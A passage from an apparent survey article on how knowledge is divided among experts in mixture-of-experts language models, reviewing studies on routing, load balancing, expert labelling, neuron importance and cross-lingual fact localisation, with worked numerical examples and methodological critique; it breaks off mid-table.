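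The same relation held for longer texts. The researchers compared 100 general web texts with 100 texts about mathematics, averaging the hidden states over each text. The more similar two texts' averages were, the more similar their use of experts, and pairs from different collections were less similar than pairs from the same one. This would explain the positive results for OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3, with domains using different experts because their hidden states differ. The router does not have to identify the domain for this to happen.

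So the router can follow subject matter only to the extent that subject matter shapes the hidden states along directions to which the router responds. How much it shapes them depends on the layer. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" went to largely the same experts in an everyday text and in one about programming. The overlap shrank in later layers because attention had added information from the surrounding words. A six-token sentence showed the same change when placed in an everyday context and a medical one. The Mixtral and OpenMoE papers may therefore be right about early layers, although OpenMoE's claim that routing is independent of context does not hold for gpt-oss-20b as a whole.

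### How load balancing affects specialisation

The second condition, which directions the router responds to, depends partly on how developers keep the experts busy. Left alone, an MoE model tends to use a few experts for everything and leave the rest untrained. Developers therefore often add a load-balancing loss, a penalty that grows when some experts receive more tokens than others. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick analyse a simplified version:

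balancing loss = ‖average routing probabilities − 1/E‖²

E is the number of experts, so the loss is zero when each expert has the same average probability. Each token's hidden state h is the sum of a part μ that all tokens share and a part ξ that is the token's own, so the router's scores are Pμ + Pξ. If there are four experts, the shared part contributes the scores (3, 0, 0, 0), and the tokens' own parts contribute scores between −1 and 1, then expert 1 scores highest for every token. To balance the load, training has to change the router until the shared part contributes the same amount to every expert, say (1, 1, 1, 1). Adding the same number to all scores changes neither the ranking nor the probabilities, so μ no longer affects the router's choices.

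The proof assumes that scores are small and that balancing is the only goal. In practice the model also has to predict text, so the effect should be weaker. In gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a balancing loss, tokens' hidden states become more alike in deeper layers, but the router's scores do not after layer 11, because the router responds less to the direction those states share. Two models trained without the loss, Moonlight and Trinity-Mini, did not show this suppression. This suggests that the loss contributes to it, but Trinity-Mini differs in other ways that limit the comparison. Its developers also used a different training algorithm, and its hidden states did not grow more alike with depth, so there was less for the router to suppress.

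What counts as "shared" depends on which tokens the loss averages over. If each small batch covers a single subject, such as mathematics, then everything typical of that subject is shared within the batch, and the loss pushes the router to spread the batch's tokens over all the experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest that this explains a 2025 finding by Qiu and colleagues, who saw specialisation by topic disappear when they enforced balance within small batches instead of large ones. Lasy and colleagues make much the same argument. A weak link between experts and subjects may therefore be partly a side effect of how developers train MoE models, and does not necessarily show how knowledge would divide without enforced balance.

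### Different experts for the same question

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick tested whether two texts with the same content use the same experts. They took solutions that 60 reasoning models had produced for 30 problems from a mathematics competition, and examined which experts these solutions activated in three MoE models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of the router's choices. They measured the overlap between two solutions as the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

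Solutions to the same problem from different models had an overlap of about 60%, as did solutions to different problems from the same model. The overlap was much higher only for repeated solutions to the same problem from the same model. The router's choice of experts apparently depends about as much on which model wrote a solution as on which problem it solves.

Two sets of 20 experts that share 15 contain 25 different experts in total, so a 60% overlap (15/25) means that three quarters of each set is shared. Since all 30 problems are mathematical, the result concerns differences within one subject, and mathematics as a whole could still use different experts from law. The result does count against the idea that an expert, or a fixed group of experts, is responsible for the content of a particular problem.

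The experts used for a prompt are also a poor guide to those used for the answer. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick compared pairs of requests in the model Ling-mini. Some pairs asked for different concepts explained in the same style, some for one concept explained in plain or in mathematical language, and some for competition problems solved in different languages. The two prompts in each pair used nearly identical experts. Once the model began to answer, expert use stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and the routing of the prompts did not indicate which would happen. A search for "the experts for this topic" that runs only prompts through the model can therefore miss experts that matter for the answer.

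In the deeper layers of gpt-oss-20b, even unrelated prompts used the same experts. An exam question and an encyclopaedia article about Wimbledon, for example, had almost identical patterns of expert use. In each of the last two layers, keeping only the 12 experts that a single hand-written paragraph had used most, and dropping the other 20, increased the model's error in predicting prompts on four different topics by less than 10%. The same cut made predictions considerably worse when the text included the model's answers.

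Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick propose that the last layers prepare the output while the model is still reading. Answers from gpt-oss-20b begin with nearly the same few tokens whatever the question, so the hidden states in those layers converge and the router picks the same experts. As evidence, they report that the effect weakened when they removed the standard formatting around the prompt, and that they found no comparable effect in ERNIE-4.5, which does not write out its reasoning before answering.

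### The standing committee

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, claim that the same few experts, which they call a standing committee, dominate whatever the subject. To find the committee, they sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, into nine domains such as physics, humanities, and business and law. For each domain, they ranked the experts in each layer by average routing weight. Candidates for the committee had to be among the top k in more than 80% of the domains. They then kept each candidate that no other candidate beat on both average rank and steadiness of rank.

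| Model | Experts per layer | Active per token | Committee size | Committee's share of routing weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 1–3 | 14.5–44.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 6 | 1–4 | 20.4–70.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 1–5 | 14.2–67.0% |

The ranges cover all MoE layers of each model. The highest value is in layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where four of 64 experts receive 70.5% of the weight. DeepSeek-V2-Lite also has two shared experts, which the table leaves out. Its designers added them to handle general knowledge so that the other experts could specialise, which makes it surprising to find a committee among those others.

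If a router picked the same six experts every time and weighted them equally, any four of them would have a 67% share, so these high shares add little to the more basic finding that the router picks nearly the same experts in every domain. The top-k sets for any two domains overlapped by 87% on average. With sets of eight, a single difference lowers the overlap to 7/9, or 78%, so in most comparisons the sets were identical or differed by one expert.

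Much of this may come from Wang, Xu and colleagues recording the routing weights, by default, only at the last token of each question. Prompts for multiple-choice tests usually end the same way, for instance with "Answer:", and the model's task at that point is always to produce a letter. The bound on router scores means that similar hidden states at that token would have to lead to similar experts, even if the router had treated the physics and history questions very differently a few words earlier.

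To check whether their result depends on the multiple-choice format, the researchers repeated the analysis for DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 web texts in ten languages, sorted into four groups. They again found committees of one to four experts with 12% to 66% of the weight, but most of the members were different. In the 14 layers for which the paper lists both committees, only 8 of the 28 members found on web text also belong to the one found on MMLU. This overlap is far more than chance would produce among 64 experts, but far less than one would expect if a fixed core handled every kind of text. The committee also changed with the number of experts allowed to run, and only 39% of the original members remained when OLMoE used six experts instead of eight.

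In OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the router repeatedly sent words such as "the", "in", "Which" and "Suppose" to the same few committee members in several domains, whereas it sent chemical symbols and financial terms to many different experts depending on context. Wang, Xu and colleagues conclude from this that the committee handles syntax and the framing of a problem, and that peripheral experts handle the knowledge of each domain. The examples fit the claim about the committee, but the claim about peripheral experts is a guess about what they contain, based only on which tokens they receive.

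Wang, Xu and colleagues also suppressed the committee in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one layer at a time. The model's accuracy on MMLU fell from 39% to 12% when they did this in an early layer and to 3% in a late one, and the share of questions without an answer rose from 3% to more than a third. These experts clearly matter for producing answers, but the damage may have little to do with their membership in a committee. The researchers acknowledge that they did not systematically compare it with the effect of suppressing random experts, or others that the router picks equally often.

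### Documents that cluster by their routing

*GigaChat Family* (GigaChat team, 2025), from the Russian company SaluteDevices, reports a result that at first seems to contradict all this. For each document in a sample of the Pile, the team counted how often each expert in each layer was active across the whole text and divided by the text's length. The model has 64 routed experts in each MoE layer, so each document becomes a list of well over a thousand numbers. A clustering algorithm given only these lists formed groups that corresponded to domains, including sports, cooking, biology and programming.

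The team then picked the experts that were at least three times as active in a cluster as expected and made the router favour them. When it favoured the sports experts, the model wrote about sports. This suggests the link between experts and domains is causal and not just a correlation. But the evidence is thin, consisting of a picture of the clusters and examples of generated text, without a score for either. The team also warns that the intervention may make the model worse at modelling language.

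Documents can cluster by domain even if no expert belongs to a domain. Suppose an expert is active on 12% of the tokens in sports texts and on 10% of those in cooking texts. If the two kinds of text are equally common, its preference for sports is 0.12/0.11, or 1.09, and nobody would call it a sports expert. In a document of 1,000 tokens, it is active about 120 times if the subject is sports and about 100 times if it is cooking. Chance alone makes such a count vary by about 10, so one expert separates the two only moderately well. With 100 experts that lean one way or the other by this much and vary independently, the separation is ten times as large, and confusing a sports text with a cooking text becomes almost impossible. (Neighbouring tokens and experts are not really independent, so the gain would be smaller in a real model.)

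Such small differences would barely be noticeable in the Pile test on gpt-oss-20b, where most preferences were near 1. They could also arise in a model that routed only by token identity, because texts about cooking contain more words like "oven". Clusters of documents are therefore not evidence that a router detects topics rather than individual tokens.

The standing committee is compatible with the clusters for similar reasons. The GigaChat team added up choices over all the tokens of a document, where differences in vocabulary can accumulate, whereas Wang, Xu and colleagues mostly looked at one token at the end. Even at that token, between 30% and 86% of the routing weight goes to experts outside the committee, which can differ from domain to domain. In fact, Wang, Xu and colleagues looked for a committee only among domains whose questions were routed differently enough to separate them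 from the other domains. A document's subject can thus be easy to read from the pattern of routing over many experts, even though the most heavily used experts are the same for every subject.

### Superposed specialisation

An expert can be specialised even if it has only weak preferences for broad domains. Lasy and colleagues propose that each expert specialises in several narrow, unrelated kinds of text, which they call superposed specialisation by analogy with the superposition of features in neurons. Their example is an expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b that responds to words for injuries such as "bruised", the notation of code and mathematics, the endings of brand names, and the names of electronic components such as diodes and resistors.

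Some experts must handle more than one subject, since texts contain far more narrow subjects than a layer has experts. Lasy and colleagues expect an expert's subjects to be unrelated, because subjects that rarely occur together, like rare features in superposition, interfere little with each other. Bruises and diodes, for example, would interfere less than bruises and fractures. Under the alternative, which they call domain specialisation, one expert would take related subjects such as anatomy, diseases and medical procedures.

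To see what the router responds to, they used SAEs trained on the hidden states before each layer. For each expert, they trained a linear classifier to predict from the active features whether the router would choose that expert. They report F1, which combines the share of predicted choices that were right with the share of actual choices that the classifier predicted. A perfect classifier would score 1, and one that always predicted "yes" would score about 0.22, since both models in the table use an eighth of their experts for each token.

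| Prediction based on | OLMoE-1B-7B, layer 11 | gpt-oss-20b, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Current token | 0.564 | 0.296 |
| Current and previous token | 0.633 | 0.356 |
| Largest entries of the hidden state | 0.666 | 0.586 |
| Largest principal components | 0.680 | 0.536 |
| SAE features | 0.740 | 0.730 |

In the middle of gpt-oss-20b, therefore, knowing the token is little better than always answering "yes", which rules out routing by token identity in that layer. The token is more informative near the beginning of the model. The current and previous token score 0.535 in layer 4 and 0.411 in layer 20, while the features score 0.569 in layer 4 and 0.789 in layer 20. This fits the experiment with the word "apple".

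Hidden states should predict routing, because the router computes its scores from them. Comparing the last three rows is more informative, since they use the same number of non-zero values per token (32 in OLMoE, 128 in gpt-oss-20b). In gpt-oss-20b, the features do better than the other two in four of the five layers tested. In layer 16, where the autoencoder reconstructs the hidden states worst, plain entries of the hidden state do better (0.559 against 0.439). Good predictions also need many features at once. In layer 12, the score rises from 0.185 with one active feature per token to 0.632 with 32.

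To test the claim that an expert's subjects are unrelated, Lasy and colleagues took the 20 features that best predict each expert, had a language model describe them, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert covered a single domain, all its features should fall into one cluster. Each expert's features fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. Random assignment would give about 16.6, so the experts are roughly a third of the way from random to perfectly coherent.

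Lasy and colleagues take this as evidence for superposed specialisation, but their test makes it rather hard to find evidence for the alternative. With 50 clusters, a domain as broad as medicine might cover several, so even a medical expert would probably not score 1. The method also assigns each feature to at most one expert, which prevents two experts from sharing a subject and may push some of them towards odd combinations. The numbers do rule out the typical expert having a single narrow topic.

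Finally, the researchers tested whether people could understand an expert from a description. A language model wrote a description of each expert from text passages grouped by 45 features, and a second model used it to judge which new passages would activate the expert. The average F1 was 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE. Lists of each expert's most frequent tokens scored 0.30 and 0.34, and always answering "yes" would score 0.26. Descriptions can therefore be better if they can list several unrelated subjects, but they remain far from complete. For gpt-oss-20b, somewhat more than half of the passages the second model picked did not activate the expert.

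Superposed specialisation also limits what we can conclude from reports of language or safety experts. An expert that is unusually active on Spanish may still process mostly other input. It could handle Spanish separately, for example in neurons that respond only to that language, but the router's choices cannot show this.

### A model in which each task has its own expert

*A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under formal assumptions, an MoE transformer can divide knowledge neatly, with one expert per task. A task there consists of sentence templates with two gaps and a table of pairs that fill them. For example, one task might have the template "_ is in _." with the pairs Paris–France and Madrid–Spain, and another might have "_ is spoken widely in _." with English–Canada and Hindi–India.

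The proof constructs a model with a single layer, two attention heads and a router that picks one expert per token. One head extracts the template and the position in it, regardless of the subject. The other extracts the subject, regardless of the template. The router uses the template to choose the expert for the task, and that expert looks up the subject in its table. The model can put as much of its probability on valid next words as one likes, short of all of it. The expert for a task needs at most

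L · T + N

neurons, where L is the length of the longest template, T the number of templates for the task, and N a number larger than any task's table of facts. With 10 templates of up to 7 tokens and tables of fewer than 1,000 facts, that is 7 × 10 + 1,000 = 1,070 neurons. The size does not depend on how many other tasks the model has to handle.

Nandakumar and colleagues present the theorem as theoretical support for observations of specialised experts. It shows that such a division is possible, but not whether training would produce it, because the proof sets the weights by hand. It also doesn't give MoE models an advantage in this respect, since a companion theorem constructs a dense transformer in which each task likewise uses only a small group of neurons. Tasks are also harder to tell apart in natural language than in the templates. "Paris is" and "English is" begin sentences from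 different tasks, but at that point they differ only in the subject, which the router is supposed to ignore.

Nandakumar and colleagues compared training objectives in experiments with artificial facts. Experts matched tasks much more clearly when the objective explicitly rewarded routing by task than under the standard objectives alone.

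## What individual experts compute

The router's choices show which experts process a token, but not what those experts compute. An expert can add almost nothing to the hidden state, or it can perform the same narrow operation on text about many subjects. To find out what an expert computes, researchers have to examine its neurons and the vector it adds to the hidden state.

### Neurons inside experts

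Each expert has its own neurons (768 in Qwen3-30B-A3B). In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) expected these neurons to be less polysemantic than those of a dense layer. An expert receives only the tokens the router sends it, so it has fewer properties to distinguish and less need to store them in superposition. To test this, they used k-sparse probing on six MoE models and six dense ones. They looked for 58 properties: parts of speech, elements of LaTeX (a markup language for mathematical text), code constructs, and simple token traits such as containing a digit.

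For each property, Herbst and colleagues probed every layer of the dense models and every expert of the MoE models, then compared the best layer with the best expert. In the MoE models, a single neuron often predicted the property almost as well as 64 neurons, while single neurons in dense models did much worse. OLMoE-1B-7B also beat OLMo-7B, a dense model that has about the same total number of parameters but uses about seven times as many for each token. Among the MoE models, Mixtral, which runs 2 of 8 experts, scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of 128. Herbst and colleagues conclude that neurons become more monosemantic as routing gets sparser, meaning that each neuron comes closer to responding to only one thing.

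The comparison favours MoE models, though, especially those with many experts. The best expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B was chosen from 6,144, whereas no dense model had more than 36 layers to choose from. The best of thousands of probes will score higher than the best of 36 even if the typical expert is no cleaner. Chance also affects the expert scores more, because each probe uses only the tokens that its expert receives. Of 5,000 sampled tokens, an average expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B gets about 310, and only a quarter of those are used for testing.

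Selecting tokens this way can also inflate a neuron's score, because the samples were half positive and half negative before the selection but may not be afterwards. If 90% of an expert's tokens come from LaTeX formulas, a LaTeX probe that labels every token positive reaches an F1 of 0.95, compared with 0.67 on a balanced sample. The high score then comes from how the router assigns tokens, and the neuron may contribute nothing. Models with sparser routing tend to have more experts, so both problems could explain some of the trend with sparsity.

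The 58 properties concern grammar and formatting rather than facts. Even if the result is taken at face value, a neuron that cleanly marks subscripts is weak evidence that another neuron cleanly stores a fact such as the capital of Ireland.

### Labels for whole experts

If an expert's neurons are fairly clean and the router sends it related tokens, a short description might cover the whole expert. Herbst and colleagues therefore tried to label experts. They measured an expert's contribution to a token as the length of the vector it adds to the hidden state, which is its routing weight multiplied by the length of its output. They cut two million tokens of the Pile into 32-token snippets and kept, for each expert, the 40 in which its contribution peaked highest. A language model read 20 of these, along with the words that the expert's output promoted, and wrote a one-sentence label. A second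 model was then given ten more of the 40 snippets, mixed with ten chosen for other experts in the same layer, and decided which fitted the label.

They did this for 14 layers across three models. Most labels reached an F1 above 0.8, and those for Qwen3-30B-A3B often exceeded 0.9. These scores are not comparable with the lower ones of Lasy and colleagues, because always answering "yes" would score 0.67 here but far less in their test. The labels also describe only an expert's strongest responses. An average expert in OLMoE processes about 250,000 of two million tokens, so the 20 snippets behind its label may not represent the rest.

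One expert in OLMoE's last layer closes brackets in LaTeX. It receives many kinds of tokens but mostly raises the scores of closing braces, and its label reached an F1 of 1.0. Another expert, one layer earlier, has a label about role-playing games. The router sends it words such as "and", "of" and "into" in texts about such games, so its subject would not be clear from a list of its most frequent input tokens. The expert raises the scores of terms like "raid", "spell" and "DR" (damage reduction).

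A third expert shows that a label can score well and still be misleading. Its label, "Proper names and locations from non-Western cultures, especially Asian and African", has an F1 of 0.88. But Herbst and colleagues found that the expert responds to letter sequences common in those names, such as "iy" and "az", and promotes similar-looking sequences. The website name "GuruFocus" also activates it. The expert seems to deal mainly with spelling, so someone who trusted the label might mistakenly look here for knowledge about Asia and Africa.

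To test whether experts affect the output as their labels suggest, the researchers had a language model write 20 sentences for each of 30 experts in OLMoE, using only the labels. For example, in "We need to address the elephant in the room", the labelled expert should run at "the" and raise the score of "room". They ranked the layer's experts by how much each directly added to that score. In most cases the labelled expert came first or among the top eight. But OLMoE runs eight experts per token, so a place in the top eight may show little more than that the router picked the expert. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the labelled expert out in 80% of cases, close to the 87.5% expected from random choice.

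The labels therefore predict fairly well when an expert will run. Herbst and colleagues call the test causal, but they measured contributions in undisturbed runs and did not remove any expert. An expert with a large direct contribution may still be dispensable, because other components can compensate for its removal (self-repair).

They conclude that experts perform narrow tasks rather than specializing in broad domains or processing particular tokens. As further evidence, they divided OLMoE's vocabulary into 10 to 5,000 clusters of similar words and measured how much the mix of words each expert promotes differs from the average in its layer. In late layers, the difference was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10. However, finer clusters raise such a measure almost automatically, because an expert that promotes "bee" where others promote "wolf" stands out only if the two words are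 in different clusters. Ten clusters are also a poor stand-in for subjects, since one consisted of word stems.

### Dividing a feature among experts

Another way to describe an expert is by the features it produces. *SAE Interprets MoE* reports on sparse autoencoders trained on the output of whole MoE layers. A layer's output is a weighted sum of its experts' outputs, and the encoder, before it discards small values, only multiplies this sum by fixed weights and adds a constant. The value of an active feature therefore splits exactly into one term per expert:

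feature value = Σ gⱼ (w · uⱼ) + b

Here gⱼ is the routing weight of expert j, uⱼ is that expert's output, w is the encoder's list of weights for the feature, and b is the constant.

Take two experts with routing weights 0.625 and 0.375 and outputs (4, 0) and (0, 8), and a feature with w = (0.4, 1) and b = −0.5. The first expert contributes 0.625 × 0.4 × 4 = 1, and the second contributes 0.375 × 1 × 8 = 3. The feature's value is 1 + 3 − 0.5 = 3.5. Leaving the constant aside, the second expert supplies 75% of it, although the router gave that expert the smaller weight. (If an expert's term is negative, the researchers count its share as zero.)

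The analysis covered three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, with about a million features per layer. In layer 30, the largest of the eight routing weights averaged 0.23, but the expert with the largest share of a feature supplied 51% of it on average. Some of this concentration comes from picking the largest share, since the largest of eight random parts of a total would average 34%.

Checking whether the same experts contribute most whenever a feature is active gives better evidence. The researchers averaged each expert's share over a corpus of 1.5 billion tokens and defined an expert as dominating a feature if it supplies at least 20% of the total.

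| | Layer 4 | Layer 30 | Layer 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features with one dominating expert | 57.4% | 62.1% | 56.7% |
| Features with two | 32.5% | 23.0% | 36.0% |
| Features with none | 7.0% | 13.6% | 3.7% |
| Variance in the layer's output that the autoencoder misses | 12.6% | 25.1% | 7.6% |

Most features depend mainly on one or two experts out of 128. About half of the features that an expert dominates have no other dominating expert, and nearly 40% of expert pairs share no features.

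The size of the dictionary probably affects these figures, because larger dictionaries contain narrower features. A feature that is active only in Java import statements will use much the same experts every time. In a dictionary of a few thousand broad features, more features might draw on many experts. The split is exact for whatever features the autoencoder has learned, but that doesn't mean they are the right features.

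### Coherent experts and mixed ones

To describe the experts of layer 30, the researchers had a language model explain up to 2,000 features from each expert's set. In some sets, most of the explanations concerned one subject. For expert 50, 86.7% concerned Java programming, compared with 1.9% for features drawn from the other experts. The corresponding figures were 78.6% and 3.5% for web page code in expert 57, 78.1% and 2.0% for geometry in expert 1, and 59.1% and 6.7% for arithmetic and polynomials in expert 76. No single expert covers all of code or mathematics, but some cover a recognisable part of one or the other.

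These four are among the clearest cases. A language model also wrote short labels for all 128 experts, and many combine unrelated subjects. Expert 72 is labelled "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness", and expert 111 is labelled "Python competitive programming and Star Wars". These mixed labels fit Lasy and colleagues' idea of superposed specialisation.

Whether an expert appears to cover one subject or several may depend on the labelling method. Herbst and colleagues describe OLMoE's expert for role-playing games as covering only that subject, while the corresponding expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B also covers Christian theology. The two models may differ, but a label based on 20 snippets would miss a second subject that never produced the strongest responses, whereas a sample of 2,000 features should reveal it.

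Of the 128 labels, 28 concern computing and 20 concern mathematics and reasoning. Another 36 concern textual form, language or names rather than a subject area. Medicine is divided among experts with labels such as "medical anatomy and physiology terminology" and "medical treatment and healthcare advice". *SAE Interprets MoE* only hypothesizes that removing an expert would mainly affect the features that expert dominates.

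### Which neurons matter for a domain

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, went back to neurons but ranked them across all the experts of a layer. They scored each neuron by how much it adds to the hidden state over a collection of texts:

importance = ‖w‖ · √( Σ (p · a)² ), summed over all tokens

Here a is the neuron's value for a token, p is the routing weight of its expert (zero if the expert does not run), and ‖w‖ is the length of the vector that the neuron writes. Suppose a neuron's expert runs on only two tokens, with routing weights 0.5 and 0.4, and the neuron's values are 6 and 10. The products pa are 3 and 4, and the square root of 3² + 4² is 5. If the neuron writes a vector of length 2, its importance is 2 × 5 = 10.

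They did this in six MoE models for nine groups of texts. Conversation, mathematics, medicine and Chinese each had one group of free text and one of multiple-choice questions, and code had only free text. In each layer, they selected the 6.25% of neurons with the highest importance for a group, or 6,144 of 98,304 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Two samples of documents from the same group shared 58–74% of their selected neurons, depending on the model. Samples from different groups shared 15–24%, and random sets of neurons would share 6.25%.

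The neurons found for a text depend on its format as well as its subject. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, free text and multiple-choice questions on the same subject shared 35% of their neurons, averaged over four set sizes. Texts on different subjects in the same format shared 13–18%. A set of "medical neurons" found with exam questions therefore differs substantially from one found with free text about medicine.

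The router could cause these differences simply by sending medical text and code to different experts. To check this, Zhou and colleagues calculated how much the sets would overlap if every expert ranked its neurons the same way for all subjects. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the overlap between groups would then be 29%, but the actual overlap was 16%. So even when two subjects use the same expert, they rely partly on different neurons within it.

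Vocabulary does not explain the differences either. Only 6 to 11 distinct tokens occurred in all the samples, and when the researchers scored neurons on those tokens alone, 74–91% of the gap between same-group and different-group overlap remained. The same token therefore engages different neurons in different contexts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, much of the gap depends on how many of a group's tokens each expert receives, and correcting for this reduced it from 50 to 28 percentage points. The correction hardly changed the gap in the older Qwen1.5-MoE.

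An expert's overall importance can also stay stable while the importance of its neurons changes. Between neighbouring checkpoints of OLMoE's pre-training, the expert rankings had a median correlation of 0.99 and the neuron rankings 0.94. The small shifts among neurons added up, and their rankings at the beginning and end of pre-training had a correlation of only 0.34. The training that followed pre-training barely changed the rankings, apart from a modest shift in the first step of turning the model into an assistant.

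### Experts that lean towards a domain

To connect neurons with experts, Zhou and colleagues looked at exclusive neurons, which are selected for only one group of texts. These make up 28–40% of the neurons selected for a group. An expert counts as enriched for a group if the group's share of the exclusive neurons in that expert is clearly larger than its share in the whole layer. For example, if medicine has 10% of the layer's exclusive neurons but 30% of those in one expert, that expert is enriched threefold for medicine.

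On average, 13–23% of the experts were enriched for any one group, and they held 66–83% of its exclusive neurons. The way the researchers chose these experts guarantees that they hold more than their share, so routing on new documents is a more independent check. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the enriched experts received 40% of the router's choices on texts from their own group and 14% on texts from the others. In Qwen1.5-MoE, the difference was much smaller, at 27% against 23%.

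These numbers suggest that experts specialize only partly in certain subjects. The average expert is enriched for between one and two of the nine groups. The enriched experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B make up 16% of all its experts, so an even distribution would give them 16%, only slightly more than the 14% they receive from other groups.

Zhou and colleagues argue that this reconciles the opposing reports on specialisation. Some experts favour medicine but none is reserved for it, so researchers can reach opposite conclusions depending on which they look for. This convincingly explains how both observations can hold in one model. It may not explain the original disagreement, however, because one of the best-known negative results came from Mixtral, which is not among the six models.

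The enrichment figures also don't show what an expert's several uses have in common. The nine groups are broad and mix subject, language and format. One of the mathematics groups includes general science questions. An expert that closes brackets and one that handles polynomials and an unrelated topic could both be enriched for mathematics, and their figures would look the same.

### Removing a domain's neurons

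A model may not need a neuron that has high importance, so Zhou and colleagues set the top 10% of neurons for a group to zero in every layer and tested the model on matching tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| Test | Neurons removed | Original | Random 10% removed | Top 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | Code | 87.2 | 84.1 | 0.0 |
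| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Mathematics, free text | 76.4 | 75.7 | 0.0 |
| CMMLU (exam questions in Chinese) | Chinese, multiple choice | 83.8 | 81.0 | 25.5 |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | Medicine, multiple choice | 69.2 | 62.8 | 41.8 |

The other models also lost nearly all their ability to solve the programming and school mathematics problems. The random control shows that the damage depends on which neurons are missing, not just how many. This is strong evidence that the selected neurons are necessary, in Barez and colleagues' sense of the term.

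The test does not measure specificity, because the researchers tried each ablation only on tasks from its own domain. Most of a group's top neurons also rank high for at least one other group. Removing them may damage the model's ability to write any coherent text, which would also make it fail every programming test. To check for specificity, the researchers could remove the neurons for medicine and test the model on code.

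A change in score can also have little to do with knowledge. Qwen1.5-MoE originally answered "maybe" to 472 of the 500 questions in PubMedQA and got 14.6% right. Removing its top neurons for medical multiple-choice questions raised its accuracy to 46.4%, because it then mostly answered "yes" or "no". This was still below the 55.2% it would have scored by always answering "yes".

### Importance and stored facts

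The importance score can also be low for a neuron that supplies a fact, because the score adds up contributions over a whole collection of texts and the fact may rarely come up. A neuron that adds a vector of length 1 on each of 10,000 tokens has an importance of 100, the square root of 10,000 × 1². One that adds a vector of length 20 on the four tokens where a rare disease comes up has an importance of 40, the square root of 4 × 20². The first neuron would rank higher even if it responded to commas and the second supplied the name of the disease's cause.

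The score also doesn't account for the direction of a neuron's output, so two neurons that add opposite vectors can both rank high while cancelling each other out. A neuron that is active on medical text may help the model recognise a term, choose an answer format or recall a fact about a drug, and a measure of size can't distinguish these roles.

Which neurons count as important also depends on the texts used to compute importance. Zhou and colleagues permanently removed the less important half of the neurons in the experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The pruned model solved 4.0% of the problems in MBPP, a programming test, when they computed importance on eleven groups of texts, and 66.8% when they used only the five groups of free text.

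The sets are also too large to locate a single fact. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the set for one group contains 6,144 neurons in each of 48 layers, or about 295,000 in total. Even if all of them dealt only with medicine, the score could not identify which ones hold the correct dose of a particular drug.

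## Whether switching off experts removes a fact

In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn start from a single factual question rather than a whole domain. They look for the experts a model needs to answer it, switch those experts off, and ask the question again.

### One question in many languages

The method uses a common weakness of language models, which may recall a fact in one language but not in another. For example, a model might correctly answer "Homo habilis" when asked in English which species is usually first associated with making stone tools, but get it wrong in Bengali. The question means the same thing in both languages, so any expert that is more active when the answer is right may be involved in recalling it. These failures occur naturally, whereas causal tracing creates failures by adding noise.

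Bandarkar and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B-A3B and GLM-4.5-Air on 783 questions, mostly about obscure facts. They asked 383 of the questions in 12 languages each, 250 in 31, and 150 about prehistory in 42. GLM-4.5-Air has 106 billion parameters and 45 MoE layers, each with a shared expert and 128 others, of which eight run per token. It answered 9 questions correctly in every language, 292 in none, and 482 in only some. The method needs both successes and failures on the same question, so it could use only those 482. Qwen3 had 419 such questions.

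### Selecting the experts

For each question and language, the researchers average every expert's routing weight over all tokens of the question and answer, counting zero wherever the expert did not run. They then try to exclude experts that help with answering questions in general. They ignore the first and last few layers, where routing depends strongly on the language. They also drop any expert that ranks among the 1% most heavily weighted for more than 5% of a dataset's questions, which removes about 5% of all experts. Finally, they subtract each expert's average weight in that language, so that an expert with a high weight throughout Bengali does not score highly for that reason alone.

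The main step is the Mann-Whitney U test, a rank test that checks whether an expert's remaining values tend to be higher in the languages where the model was right. Say the model was right in four languages, where an expert's values are 0.020, 0.014, 0.011 and 0.009, and wrong in three, where they are 0.004, 0.001 and −0.003. All four "right" values are higher than all three "wrong" ones. There are 35 ways to choose which four of the seven values belong to the right answers, so the probability of this happening by chance is 1/35, or about 3%. This is below the 5% limit, so the expert passes.

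With more than 4,000 experts tested, about 200 could pass a 5% limit by chance. The researchers therefore also require a minimum difference between the two medians, 0.01 for GLM and 0.005 for Qwen3. In the example the medians are 0.0125 and 0.001, so the expert passes this test too. If more than 25 experts remain for a question, the researchers keep only the 25 best-ranked.

The rank test needs a reasonable number of both correct and incorrect answers. If a model answers correctly in only one of 12 languages, even an expert with its highest value in that language cannot pass, because the probability of that happening by chance is 1/12 (8%). This probably helps explain why the method found experts in GLM for only 134 of the 202 usable questions in the 12-language set, but for all 122 in the 42-language set.

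### Asking again without them

Bandarkar and colleagues switch an expert off by lowering its router score to the lowest in the layer, so the next expert in the ranking takes its place. For example, a layer might run the top two of four experts, whose router probabilities are 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. If expert 1 is switched off, experts 2 and 3 run, with their weights rescaled to 0.67 and 0.33. The layer still produces a normal kind of output, which avoids some of the damage caused by setting values to zero.

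They switched off all the experts selected for a question at once, then asked the question again in every language. As controls, they switched off the experts selected for a different question, or the same number of randomly chosen experts from the same range of layers.

| | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
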